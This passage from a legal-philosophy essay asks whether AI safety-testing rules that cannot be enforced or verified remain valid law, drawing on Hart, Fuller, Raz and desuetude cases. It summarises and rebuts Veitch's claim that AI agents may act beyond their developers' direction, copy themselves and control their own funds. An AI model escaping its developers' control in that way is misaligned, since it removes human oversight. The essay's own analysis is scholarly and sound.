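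Hart conceded that there may be little or no point in telling people about their obligations unless officials generally punish offenders. He compared this to cricket, where calling a batsman out presupposes that the umpire and scorer will take the usual steps. One draft dodger who escapes punishment does not change that background. The testing rule in case C is harder, because nobody who lies in a report ever gets caught. But Hart was writing about the system of sanctions as a whole, which still works in case C, so his theory does not require that offenders be punished under every rule. Reminding developers of this particular duty may still seem pointless. Hart's account of obligation offers one answer. A rule imposes an obligation when people insist on conformity and put serious pressure on those who deviate, and that pressure may consist largely of shame and guilt. He gave rules requiring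 honesty as a typical example, and an engineer can feel guilty about a lie that no regulator will discover.

Some theorists went further than Holmes and held that a statute is only a *source* of law until a court applies it. Hart replied in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a court exists only because rules give certain people the power to decide cases, so not all rules can be predictions of what courts do. He compared courts to the official scorer in a game. Players can keep score honestly without a scorer. Appointing one makes the rulings final but doesn't change the scoring rule, so a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the ruling stands. A regulator that accepts a false report makes a similar mistake. The comparison is imperfect because the players can see that the batsman never moved, whereas in case C only the developer knows that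 the report is false.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "validity". The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, following the earlier scholar Wróblewski, uses "operative validity" for something close to efficacy and "systemic validity" for a rule's conformity to lawmaking procedure. An unenforced testing rule can have systemic validity but lack operative validity, which is the kind Holmes cared about.

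### Fuller on rules that guide nobody

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart, the American jurist Lon Fuller complained of writers who simply announce that law *is* a sovereign's command or a prediction of state force, and asked what purpose such definitions serve. He started from what law is for, which he took to be governing people's conduct by rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told the story of Rex, a well-meaning king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must follow the rules they have announced.

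Case D fails the requirement that rules be possible to obey. The legislature is at fault, because the text was defective from the first day. Every developer with a model on the market is breaking the law, so the regulator can fine any developer it dislikes. Case B fails the requirement that official action match the declared rule. The text is fine, but the responsible official tells developers not to worry about the testing it requires, so a developer planning its budget has to guess whether to rely on the statute or the official.

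A legislature might demand an impossible test on purpose, to make companies invent one. Fuller considered something similar. He noted that a good teacher may ask for more than the pupils can manage and then praise them for what they achieved. But when citizens fall short, an official must either punish people who did their best, which is unjust, or ignore the violations, which teaches everybody that the law is not serious. So if the AI regulator is at all humane, case D will tend to turn into case B.

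Fuller treated meeting his eight requirements as mostly a matter of degree. Only a total failure on one of them would mean there was no law, and he was mainly thinking of whole legal systems. Case A, with its understaffed regulator, is therefore a partial failure. An office that examines two developers in ten is closer to acting on the declared rule than one that examines none, and no particular number of inspections turns the rule into law.

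Fuller's own remarks suggest that Case C fails one of his eight tests, even though the officials punish every lie they can find. He argued that the law should not make private homosexual acts between consenting adults a crime, because nobody could enforce such a law and its presence in the statute book would invite blackmail. He described the result as a large gap between the written law and its enforcement. By that reasoning, an unverifiable testing rule also fails to match official action, and an engineer who kept the original results could blackmail the company. But Fuller said only that a legislature *ought not* to pass such a law, not that the law would be void. His example also differs in an important way, since the adults were hurting nobody and a false safety report might hide a serious danger.

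Hart was not convinced that Fuller's eight requirements were moral. In a review of Fuller's book, he wrote that they are principles of effective lawmaking, and that one could just as well speak of the morality of poisoning, whose principles would include avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit. If Hart was right, cases B and D show only that the testing rule is badly drafted or badly run, and a positivist can say so while still calling it law. Fuller thought the requirements had a moral side because lawmaking involves a kind of exchange, in which a government asks people to keep certain rules and assures them that it will judge them by those rules. If the government breaks that assurance completely, he thought, people no longer have any basis for a duty to obey. The argument is more persuasive about obedience than about validity. A developer that has spent a fortune on testing, and then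 hears the regulator excuse its rivals, has good reason to think that the government has not kept its side of the exchange.

### Schauer on coercion

In *The Force of Law* (2015), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that sanctions are important for understanding law, but he did not revive John Austin's definition of law as a command backed by threats. He accepted that law can exist without coercion, but objected that philosophers had concluded from this that coercion was not worth their attention. A feature can be typical of a thing, and important for understanding it, without being present in every instance. Most birds fly, for example, and an account of birds that omitted flight because penguins cannot fly would leave out a great deal.

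Schauer also distinguished obeying the law from doing what it happens to require. Most people would refrain from murder even if it were legal, so the fact that they don't commit it is no evidence that the law influences them. The evidence has to come from cases where the law requires people to do something they would rather not do, and he thought sanctions made a large difference in those cases.

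A developer whose engineers would test thoroughly anyway is not obeying the testing rule in this sense. The rule is needed when a company gets an alarming result a week before launch, and in case C nobody can check what the company reports at that point. For Schauer the duty would still be law, but an unusual kind, because it would be weak in the situations where law is typically strong.

Hart would reply that rules also help people who are willing to follow them. Besides the bad man, he mentioned a "puzzled man" who will do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. A conscientious developer may not know how much testing is enough, and a statute that specifies the amount is useful to it even without fines.

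### Whether an unenforceable rule deserves obedience

A rule can be legally valid without being legitimate, so the testing rule's legitimacy needs a separate argument. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate for a person if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. An authority can therefore be legitimate for some people and not others. In Raz's example, an expert on drugs might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of medicines, although most people are.

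Frontier developers could claim to be in the expert's position, since they surely know more about their own models than a few dozen officials do. On the technical question of how to run a test, they might be right, and the rule would then have less authority over them than over a newcomer. But their technical knowledge gives them no special insight into whether to tell the truth, and it doesn't remove the financial pressure on their judgement. A company that stands to lose a great deal of money by delaying a launch is badly placed to decide, at that moment, whether a test result is worrying enough to justify the delay. It may well make better decisions by following a rule it accepted in advance.

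Coordination is another reason to follow a rule. A developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if a rival releases a similar one the next week, so each developer may want a rule that binds them all. Raz accepted that a political authority normally needs some real power to be legitimate, because one that nobody follows cannot coordinate anything. In his theory, enforcement therefore matters for legitimacy in a way it does not for the validity of a single rule. In case C, the testing rule's authority comes partly from coordination, and that part depends on whether rivals are telling the truth, which a developer cannot observe. The part that comes from better judgement does not depend on rivals' honesty.

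### The honest firm's complaint

Suppose two developers each find that their model gives real help to someone making a weapon. One reports it and spends four months fixing the problem. The other reports that all is well and launches on time. The honest developer is now four months behind and has a worrying report on the public record, while its rival has a clean one. Customers cannot tell that the clean report is false, and some will switch to the rival. If this goes on for years, more and more of the models in use will come from companies that lie, the reverse of what the legislature wanted.

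Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone who keeps promises where nobody else does makes himself a prey to others. He concluded that the laws of nature always bind people to *want* to follow them, but bind them to act only where there is enough security that others will too. A developer might make the same argument about the testing rule. Hart's 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* argues from fairness that people who limit their own freedom under shared rules have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. The lying developer therefore wrongs its honest competitor as well as the public.

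It does not follow that the honest developer may lie too. Its complaint is against its rival and the legislature that wrote a rule it could not police. The people the report is supposed to protect have done nothing unfair to it. Also, in case C no developer knows whether its rivals are lying. If suspicion were enough to cancel the duty, it would always be cancelled for everyone, which would most suit those who wanted to lie anyway. A developer that finds the burden intolerable can say publicly that it has not run the tests. It would probably become the only company to pay a fine, but it would deceive nobody. The rule's unfairness seems to me a much better excuse for open refusal than for a false report.

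The argument is stronger against the rule's testing requirement than against its truthfulness requirement. If expensive tests drove every careful developer out of business, following the rule would no longer help anyone act on the reasons behind it, and by Raz's test it would lose its authority. Nobody can say exactly when that would happen, but well before then the unfairness is a reason to repair the rule, for instance by protecting insiders who report lies, paying for the tests with public money, or limiting the duty to things an inspector can check. None of this affects the rule's legal validity. A judge in a case about a false report would ask whether it was false, and would be unlikely to care that a competitor's was false too.

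### Has AI outrun law?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) makes the more radical claim that AI is moving beyond the reach of law altogether. Veitch takes the term "a-legality" from the legal theorist Hans Lindahl, who uses it for conduct that nobody can classify as legal or illegal. In Veitch's account, companies first develop AI within the law or through its loopholes, which he calls "venture legalism". Later, their systems begin to reason and act in ways that programmers no longer direct, and legal categories stop applying. He argues that an AI agent is not a legal person, that prison and fines do not deter it, and that it can move or copy itself quickly. He compares regulating it to reading a criminal statute to a horse. He expects authoritarian states to fail as well, because they depend on threats and loyalty, which do not work on software.

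The best reply starts from Veitch's own example, in which AI companies copy huge amounts of text and images from the internet to train their models. The companies think this is lawful and many copyright holders think it is unlawful, but Veitch accepts that both sides treat it as one or the other. A developer that files a false test report is likewise acting either lawfully or unlawfully. The testing rule applies to companies, which have bank accounts and directors, and a court can classify what they did however strange their products are.

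The horse example does not help Veitch much either. The law does not address horses, but it can make an owner pay for the damage a horse does. Veitch anticipates the objection that law can change, and answers that restraining AI would mean giving up property, individual rights and other foundations of modern law. That may be true of the wholesale transformation he wants, but fining a company for lying to a regulator would not require giving up any of these.

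Veitch's argument has force where an agent runs on computers in many countries and has no identifiable owner. He cites work by Hu and colleagues on agents that operate on blockchains and control their own money and computing power. A court may find nobody to hold responsible for what such an agent does. But a developer trained the underlying model, and a duty to test before release applies while that developer is still within reach. Veitch mostly shows that enforcement gets harder after release, which is a point about efficacy. He needs a further argument to show that the conduct is neither legal nor illegal, and he does not supply one for developers.

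### Obsolete rules and rules that never worked

Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, asks what lawyers mean when they call a rule obsolete. He reviewed 62 works published between 1930 and 2024 in English, Portuguese and Spanish, and compared the examples they gave. On the definition he arrives at, a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have mainly desirable effects. He finds four ways in which this happens, and a rule can suffer from several at once:

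- People become less likely to obey the rule, or officials to enforce it. The internet did this to copyright by making copying cheap and policing expensive.
- People obey the rule but it no longer achieves its aim. American wiretapping law protected messages in transit, and a court held that the Secret Service had not violated it by reading emails stored on a seized computer.
- The aim itself disappears. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her children, which made less sense once paternity tests existed.
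- The rule starts to do harm. Landowners once owned the air above their land without limit, which would have made air travel impossible.

Only the first of these is a loss of efficacy, and it implies little about validity, as the copyright example shows. Millions of people have infringed copyright online, and courts still award damages for it. Salvador treats each kind of obsolescence as a matter of degree and says that finding a rule obsolete does not by itself require anyone to repeal or revise it. He also admits that he cannot yet measure obsolescence and that people disagree about which effects are desirable. That disagreement is a serious problem in case B, where an official could call the testing rule obsolete and mean little more than that they dislike it.

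The main objection to applying the concept of obsolescence to AI duties is that a rule becomes obsolete only if something changes after it is enacted. Salvador himself distinguishes obsolete rules from rules that fail because of a defect in their design. In case D the required test did not exist when the legislature demanded it, and in case C nobody could detect a false report on the day the rule took effect, so neither rule has become obsolete. A testing rule could become obsolete if, say, tests that used to reveal dangerous capabilities stopped working on newer models. Without such a change, the legislature made its mistake at the start, and the usual remedies for old statutes, such as expiry dates and periodic review, would come too late.

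The older works in Salvador's sample focus less on new technology than on statutes that go unenforced for decades and then come back into use. The fear was that a government might suddenly enforce a rule that citizens had reasonably forgotten. This happened in England in 1977, when a court convicted the editor and the publisher of the newspaper *Gay News* of blasphemous libel, more than fifty years after the last conviction for that crime. Salvador, who mentions the case but places it in Canada, concludes from it that a crime can still exist after a long period without enforcement.

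## What courts have decided about disused statutes

The *Gay News* prosecution could go ahead because English law has no way for a crime to lapse through disuse. Roman law had one, the doctrine of desuetude. The jurist Julian gave the classic argument for it in the second century. He wrote that statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them, so it should not matter whether they express their will by voting or by what they do. He concluded that a statute can be repealed by everyone's silent agreement as well as by a legislature's vote.

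Under Roman law, disuse of a statute did not by itself amount to agreement to abandon it. Johnson (2022) gives two reasons in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*. Judges might have had no cases because hardly anyone broke the statute, or the emperor might have spared a few offenders on the merits of their cases. A statute lapsed only when people had disregarded it so widely and for so long that one could infer a custom of not observing it.

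The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny took the same view in the nineteenth century. He thought that statutes and customs both expressed a people's shared sense of law, so a newer custom could displace an older statute. But if no case had arisen to which the statute applied, there was no evidence of a newer custom, and the statute stood. The acts that made up a custom had to be numerous, uniform and repeated over a long period, and acts that followed the opposite rule interrupted the custom. Some commentators also required that people know about the statute they were ignoring.

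### Where the doctrine holds

Scottish courts accepted desuetude for Acts that Scotland's Parliament passed before the 1707 union with England, and they too required open and widespread breach. Writers disagree about the rest of Europe. Suber, in *Amendment by Desuetude*, calls the doctrine common in countries whose law descends from Rome, whereas Johnson finds it in Germany and Norway and reports that the French, Spanish, Dutch and Italian traditions rejected it. South Africa inherited it through Roman-Dutch law. In *Green v Fitzgerald* (1914), its Appellate Division held that adultery was no longer a crime because the prohibition had fallen into disuse. India's Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in principle in 1995, in a dispute between the city of Pune and the manufacturer Bharat Forge over a local tax on goods. The court required long disuse and a contrary practice of some duration,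 much as the Romans had.

English judges once seemed open to desuetude, the idea that a statute can lapse through disuse. Henry VII filled his treasury by prosecuting people under forgotten statutes. When Empson and Dudley, the officials who had helped him, later stood trial, they pleaded that it was not for them to decide which laws were obsolete, but the plea did not save them. The compiler of a 1608 table of statutes marked some of them "OB", for *obsoletum*. In 1712 an English court refused to apply a statute only seven years old because practice had gone against it ever since Parliament passed it. But the jurists Edward Coke and William Blackstone held that custom could not generally prevail against an Act of Parliament, and modern English cases unanimously reject desuetude.

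Johnson connects this hostility with Austin's view that a command remains law even when people disobey it. Austin did require some chance of a penalty, but prosecutors could usually still seek the penalty in a disused statute, so Austin would have agreed with the English judges in most cases.

### Settlers, restaurants and contraceptives

The strongest early American decision in favour of desuetude is *Hill v. Smith* (1840), in which the Supreme Court of Iowa made a buyer pay for a claim to land that still belonged to the United States. In January 1837 E. S. Hill signed a note in Burlington promising John Smith and Brothers $1,000 for the claim and the improvements on the land. When the sellers sued for the money, Hill argued that the sale was illegal under an 1807 Act of Congress. The Act let the President remove settlers from public land, and anyone who stayed after three months' notice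 faced a $100 fine and up to six months in prison.

The court could have decided the case on narrower grounds. The legislature of Wisconsin Territory, which then included Iowa, had made such contracts enforceable in 1836, and the Act of 1807 punished settlers without declaring their contracts void. But the judges also considered whether the Act was still in force. Nobody had used it against ordinary settlers in more than thirty years. Meanwhile, Congress had rewarded people who settled on public land, and had set up a government for the territory before selling any of the land there. If the Act were still in force, nearly all of Iowa's 25,000 people might face prison under a law most of them had never heard of.

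In *Hill*, the court declared the Act void so far as it would remove or punish the settlers. It relied on the combination of long disuse, later statutes that contradicted the Act, a government policy opposed to it, and Congress's recognition of the settlers' customs. The court wrote that custom can repeal laws as well as make them, but *Hill* is weaker support for desuetude than that language suggests, because Congress itself had sided with the settlers.

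Courts in South Carolina and Pennsylvania also approved the doctrine in the 1850s, but the state courts that had endorsed it changed course within a few decades. Since then, according to Johnson, every American jurisdiction except West Virginia has held that a statute remains in force until the legislature repeals it or it expires by its own terms. For example, a court punished fireworks sellers in Philadelphia under a 163-year-old statute, although people openly ignored it and a digest of statutes called it obsolete. The usual justification is the separation of powers, since a judge who could end a statute because officials had neglected it would be doing the legislature's work. Chivers (1992), in *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited*, adds that judges normally set a statute aside only if it violates the constitution, and have not seen disuse as a constitutional question.

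The best-known decision on disused statutes arose from an attempt to revive one. In 1872 and 1873 the assembly that governed Washington, D.C., forbade restaurants to refuse customers because of their race. An offender faced a $100 fine and the loss of his licence for a year, according to the appeal court's opinion on Justia. Officials did not enforce these laws for more than 75 years, and by 1950 the laws no longer appeared in the printed code. That January the civil rights campaigner Mary Church Terrell and three companions went to a Thompson's restaurant, where the manager refused to serve them. According to Caplan's *Eat Anywhere*, they had planned the visit as a test case and chose Thompson's because it was practically next door to their lawyers.

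A municipal judge, Frank Myers, ruled that the laws were no longer enforceable. WETA's *Eat Anywhere!* (2017) recounts that he thought they had ended by implication when a new system of government replaced the one that passed them, so his ruling did not rest on disuse. The city filed a new charge in August 1950. The Court of Appeals also held the laws unenforceable, and one of its judges relied on desuetude. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), holding that the executive's failure to enforce a law neither changes nor repeals it. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that forgotten criminal laws were hard on innocent people, but he thought this had no bearing on whether the laws were valid.

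*Thompson* is strong evidence because the Roman conditions were probably present. Restaurants in Washington had openly turned Black customers away for decades, and nobody had stopped them. The decision is hard to reconcile with Kelsen's claim that permanent disuse ends a rule in any legal system. A follower of Kelsen could reply that the disuse was not permanent, since officials did eventually apply the laws, but by that standard nobody could ever say that a statute had lapsed. The doctrine is meant to protect people from forgotten laws, but in Washington it would have let restaurants keep turning away the customers for whom the assembly had passed those laws.

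Eight years later, in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on disuse for a different purpose, to dismiss a challenge to Connecticut's 1879 ban on the use of contraceptives. The plaintiffs, who included married women in need of medical advice, wanted the ban declared unconstitutional. The state had prosecuted under it only once, in a test case against two doctors and a nurse, and had dropped the charges after winning the legal argument. Drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the leading opinion, saw an "undeviating policy of nullification" and concluded that the plaintiffs faced no real threat of prosecution. He did not hold that the ban had lapsed, although he suggested that settled practice can be "tougher and truer law" than the words of a statute.

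Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), wrote that no lawyer would advise clients to rely on a tacit agreement not to enforce a statute, and that bootlegging was still a crime during Prohibition even though many bootleggers escaped (opinion reproduced on GunCite). Less than five months after the decision, on 1 November 1961, the Planned Parenthood League of Connecticut opened a clinic in New Haven. By 10 November the police had arrested its medical director and the League's executive director, Estelle Griswold. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on using contraceptives because it violated the privacy of married couples, not because the ban had fallen into disuse.

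The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks disuse nevertheless influenced some of these privacy cases. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas ban on sex between people of the same sex, a result Sunstein called "desuetude, American style". On his reading, a state needs a strong justification to punish consensual sex under a law that has lost the public's moral support. Johnson finds the argument clever but points out that the court never expressly adopted it. Even if it had, the principle would give an AI developer little help, because a false safety report is not private conduct and most people still care whether companies lie about danger.

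### West Virginia's test

West Virginia took a different course in a case about an embezzler. In 1986 Charles Printz senior, the owner of Kable Oil, discovered that his manager, Larry Kesecker, had been stealing from the company. The thefts totaled $395,515. The two men were close and neither wanted a prosecution, so Printz's son, a lawyer, negotiated repayment. He eventually sent Kesecker a "final demand" letter offering a choice between a strict payment plan and criminal charges. An ethics committee of the state bar wanted to reprimand the son publicly.

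In *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz* (1992), the state's Supreme Court of Appeals noticed that he also appeared to have broken a statute of 1923, which made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting an offence. The court dismissed the charges against him and declared that part of the statute void. It held that a penal statute may lapse if three conditions are met:

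- The statute forbids only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them (*malum prohibitum*), and no acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*). The court imagined a statute against axe murder that nobody had used since a jury acquitted Lizzie Borden. It would still allow a prosecution, because everyone knows that garden tools are not for settling family quarrels.
- People have long broken the statute in a way that is "open, notorious and pervasive". The court supported this condition with Savigny's account of how custom forms.
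- There has been a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement. The court took this from Frankfurter's opinion in *Poe*, which described something more than paralysis among prosecutors.

All three concern whether defendants had fair notice that the state might prosecute them. The court treated this as a due process question, meaning one about the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment, and so avoided the objection that it was doing the legislature's work. It said the legislature could revive a lapsed statute by passing it again.

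The court required little proof to meet a test that sounds strict. It relied on a legal handbook that treated such bargaining as an ordinary part of practice to show open violation, and on a lack of reported cases, the last in West Virginia dating from 1938, to show non-enforcement. The remedy was narrow, and it remained a crime to ask a thief for more than he stole or to take money not to testify.

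*State of West Virginia ex rel. Charles Canterbury v. Paul Blake* (2003) is the decision closest to the testing rule, because it concerned a duty to keep records and report. A 1981 statute required anyone in the business of buying gold or gems to obtain proof of ownership, list each purchase "truly and accurately" in a book that police could inspect, and send the details to the police or sheriff within 24 hours. Violating the statute was a felony punishable by up to two years in prison. Charles Canterbury, who had run a pawnshop in Mt. Hope, faced trial for violating it.

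The sheriff of Fayette County testified that he believed nobody had ever enforced the statute in the county. An investigator surveyed the local businesses that bought or pawned gems and precious metals and found that none of them filed the required reports. The prosecution accepted this finding and argued only that the statute was too new to have lapsed. The court applied the *Printz* test, found every condition satisfied after about twenty years, and stopped the trial. It repeated a remark from *Printz* that a law with no real prosecution in twenty years is unfair to the one person a prosecutor then selects.

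*State of West Virginia v. Steven M. Askin* (2011) shows that the court did not mean that remark to help just anyone charged under an unused law. After the state annulled his law licence, Steven Askin went on giving legal advice and preparing court papers, and a judge convicted him on eleven counts of practising without a licence. He argued that the statute had lapsed because he could find no published appeal decision about a prosecution under it. The court upheld his conviction because he had not shown open and pervasive violation of the statute or a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

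### What a court does when it refuses to enforce

In June 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and prosecutors in several states looked again at bans from the nineteenth century. A West Virginia trial court blocked one that was more than 150 years old, partly on the ground of desuetude. Plaintiffs in Wisconsin also argued desuetude against an even older ban.

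Old abortion bans fit the doctrine of desuetude awkwardly. Clinics had worked openly for almost fifty years without prosecution, but that was because *Roe v. Wade* (1973) barred states from enforcing the bans. Frankfurter's "policy" and the Romans' tacit consent both assume that officials could have enforced the law and did not. Litigation in West Virginia and Wisconsin did not settle whether the doctrine applies when they could not. West Virginia's legislature passed a new ban in September 2022, an option the *Printz* court had left open, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2025 that later abortion statutes had repealed the old ban by implication.

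These disputes depend partly on what it means for a court to "strike down" a statute. In *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (2018), Jonathan Mitchell, who later helped to design Texas's 2021 abortion law, argued that federal judges cannot do this. He wrote that a court can decline to apply a statute in the case before it and can order officials not to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. If a later court changes its mind, officials can resume enforcement.

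His main example is the Civil Rights Act of 1875, which banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and railways. In 1883 the Supreme Court refused to apply the ban to private owners. Congress never repealed it, but later judges treated it as if it had disappeared, even in cases about segregation required by a state, where Congress plainly had the power to legislate.

If Mitchell is right, a court order that stopped the regulator from enforcing the testing rule would not allow developers to skip the tests. If a higher court lifted the order two years later, the regulator could pursue developers for breaches committed in the meantime, although some might have a defence, such as an expired time limit or their reliance on the earlier ruling. Mitchell compares such an order to a president's instruction not to enforce a statute, which also leaves the statute in place.

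Aceves (2022), in *The Problem with Dobbs and the Rule of Legality*, argues by contrast that *Dobbs* could not make void abortion bans enforceable. He counts nine states with bans from before *Roe* and thirteen with "trigger laws", which their legislatures wrote to take effect if *Roe* fell. In his view, *Roe* made the old bans void, and the trigger laws were void from the start. He argues that prosecuting people under either would violate the principle that there is no crime without a law, so a legislature that wants a ban has to pass a new one.

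Mitchell gives the better account of what judges do, because a judgment settles a dispute without changing the statute's text. Aceves's argument is strongest for people who acted when courts had said they were free to do so. A court could respect both points by applying an old statute only to future conduct, though Aceves would reject that compromise.

Mitchell was writing about statutes that judges consider unconstitutional, but his reasoning extends to desuetude in West Virginia, where the doctrine rests on due process. On his view, when the *Printz* court called part of a statute "void", it meant only that it would not let anyone be punished under it. The judges seem to have meant something stronger, because they said that the legislature could revive a lapsed statute by passing it again, which would be unnecessary if the old text were still law.

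### What disused laws still do

Johnson, a law professor at Pepperdine University, collects cases in which it mattered a great deal whether an unenforced law was still law. He calls a crime "dead" if people commit it openly, officials have long left the law against it unenforced, and most people no longer support that law.

Prosecutors sometimes revive disused criminal statutes without warning. In the late 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant high-school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. The authorities had arrested most of the girls after they applied for public assistance, and the prosecutor complained about what one girl's baby would cost taxpayers. Martin Luther King Jr. was the first person Alabama charged under its income tax perjury statute.

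Police can also use a disused law as a pretext for an arrest. In one Illinois case, an officer arrested Susan Kail for riding a bicycle without a bell because he suspected her of prostitution, and police found drugs in the search that followed. An appeal court ruled for her, but only because the police department had an explicit policy of enforcing every law strictly against suspected prostitutes. Johnson expects that the department would have won if it had been slightly subtler. He adds that police gain power as more people ignore a law, because they have more violators to stop.

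Disused criminal statutes can also affect civil cases, where nobody has to prosecute anyone. Courts have taken custody away from parents who lived with a new partner, because cohabitation or fornication was still a crime in the state. The Illinois Supreme Court did so in 1979, although the last recorded conviction for fornication there dated from 1916. Unmarried couples have lost tax exemptions for the same reason, and an insurer successfully refused to pay a man who had been committing adultery when he was harmed. But a Massachusetts appeal court said in a 1981 custody case that a criminal statute everyone ignores has the same practical effect as no statute.

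Johnson's evidence comes from individual cases, so it shows that disused laws can do harm but not how often. The civil cases are the most relevant to an AI developer, because an insurer or customer who wants to escape a contract has its own reasons to find out whether the developer broke the testing rule, whatever the regulator thinks.

Johnson proposes a new test based on due process. A defendant would first have to show that people had openly disregarded the statute for some material period without meaningful enforcement. Arrests on a pretext would not count as enforcement, and the period could be short if attitudes had changed quickly. The state would then have to prove that it still had a substantial interest in preventing the harm and that the statute directly advanced that interest. Johnson thinks a ban on fornication would probably fail this test, and that the Washington restaurant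 laws would survive because the city could easily show an interest in ending racial discrimination.

The state could show a strong interest behind the testing rule, since few interests are weightier than preventing mass casualties. But in case D, where the required test does not exist, the state would struggle to show that the rule directly advanced that interest, except by acting as a ban on release.

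### The testing rule under the West Virginia test

The AI laws of California and New York City cannot lapse through disuse, because neither state recognises the doctrine of desuetude. West Virginia does, and its test is the clearest that any American court has applied, so this section considers how the testing rule would fare there. The test covers penal statutes, and a judge might decide that a rule with only a civil fine is not penal. The analysis below assumes that the judge would let the argument proceed.

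A judge would ask whether the rule forbids only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them. Releasing a model without the required tests looks like a regulatory offence of that kind. In the pawnshop case, the prosecutor argued that the statute was really about theft, which is wrong in itself, and the trial judge replied that nobody had charged Canterbury with stealing. A developer could give the same reply to a claim that the testing rule is really about mass murder. But lying in the report is wrong whether or not a statute forbids it, because it deceives officials about a danger to other people's lives. The *Printz* court let only part of a statute lapse, so a judge could likewise hold that the duty to report truthfully cannot lapse even if the duty to test can.

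Case B is the clearest example of a conspicuous policy of non-enforcement, because the official in charge has announced one. Cases A and C do not qualify, because the regulator in A is held back by a lack of staff and the regulator in C is willing to act. Case D depends on what the regulator does. If it ignores every release for decades, its inaction would begin to look like Connecticut's.

The remaining condition is open, notorious and pervasive violation. In cases A and B, developers might stop filing reports, as the gold buyers of Fayette County did, and anyone who looked would notice. In case D, every release openly breaks the rule. Case C does not meet the condition at all, because if every developer filed false reports for fifty years, the public record would show fifty years of compliance.

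The reasons for the condition support the same conclusion. A hidden breach cannot create a custom, because nobody can accept or copy a practice they do not know about. A developer that lies about its test results also has fair notice. The *Printz* court remarked that the lawyer would hardly have left "so blatant a paper trail" if he had thought he was doing wrong, whereas a developer that hides its original results has shown that it did think so.

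An open secret is the best counterexample. Suppose leaks revealed every few years that the whole industry falsified its reports, newspapers printed the details, and no official ever reacted. The violation might become notorious, but this would no longer be case C, because outsiders could now prove the breaches and the regulator would be choosing to ignore them. The rule would have gone from unverifiable to unenforced, and the years of disuse could start to count only from then.

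The newness of AI rules is a weaker obstacle to desuetude than secrecy. No AI duty has existed for close to the twenty years that sufficed in Fayette County, and even New York City's law on hiring software dates only from 2021. But the English court of 1712 accepted seven years as enough, and fewer might suffice under Johnson's proposal. If developers openly broke a testing rule from the start, it could become a candidate for desuetude within a decade or two in a court that accepted the doctrine.

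The passage of time does not help a developer that files false reports. If it began in 2026 and a prosecutor caught it in 2046, the developer would have to show that the violation had been open all along, and the results it had hidden for twenty years would be evidence that it was not.

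## Statutes the executive announces it will not enforce

A developer that expects a prosecutor to read its files has a reason to hide bad results. In case B that reason mostly disappears, because the official in charge has announced that the law will not be enforced. Two American statutes have recently been in roughly this position: a law requiring the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell it, and the federal ban on cannabis. *Thompson*, the case about the Washington restaurants, already made clear that failing to enforce a federal statute does not repeal it, so the two episodes are more useful for showing how companies, banks and judges treated a law that the government had said it would not enforce.

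### A year of extensions for TikTok

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Its supporters feared that China could use TikTok, a video app belonging to the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. From 19 January 2025, the Act barred American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the US business. The penalty was $5,000 for each user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the total could reach $850 billion.

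On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), unanimously rejected the argument that the Act violated free speech. When the Act took effect two days later, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai, which hosted and delivered it, cut off service. Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening, apparently relying on informal assurances from the campaign of Donald Trump, who became president the next day. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, found this odd because the hosting companies faced more risk. They served every user, whereas an app store served only people who downloaded or updated the app.

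On 20 January Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He also ordered the Attorney General to tell the companies in writing that they had not violated the Act, and to oppose any state or private party that tried to enforce it (Rozenshtein 2025, *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement*). Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February, when the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, sent the letters (Rozenshtein 2025, *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*).

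Trump renewed the suspension four times:

| Order signed | Suspension ran until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The Act allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. He did not use that power in the first months, when no such agreements existed.

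Bondi wrote to the companies again on 5 April 2025. In the letters, which the Justice Department (2025) later released, she told Apple, Google, Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft and others that they had "committed no violation of the Act". She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period. Bondi did not explain why she left this out of the other letters.

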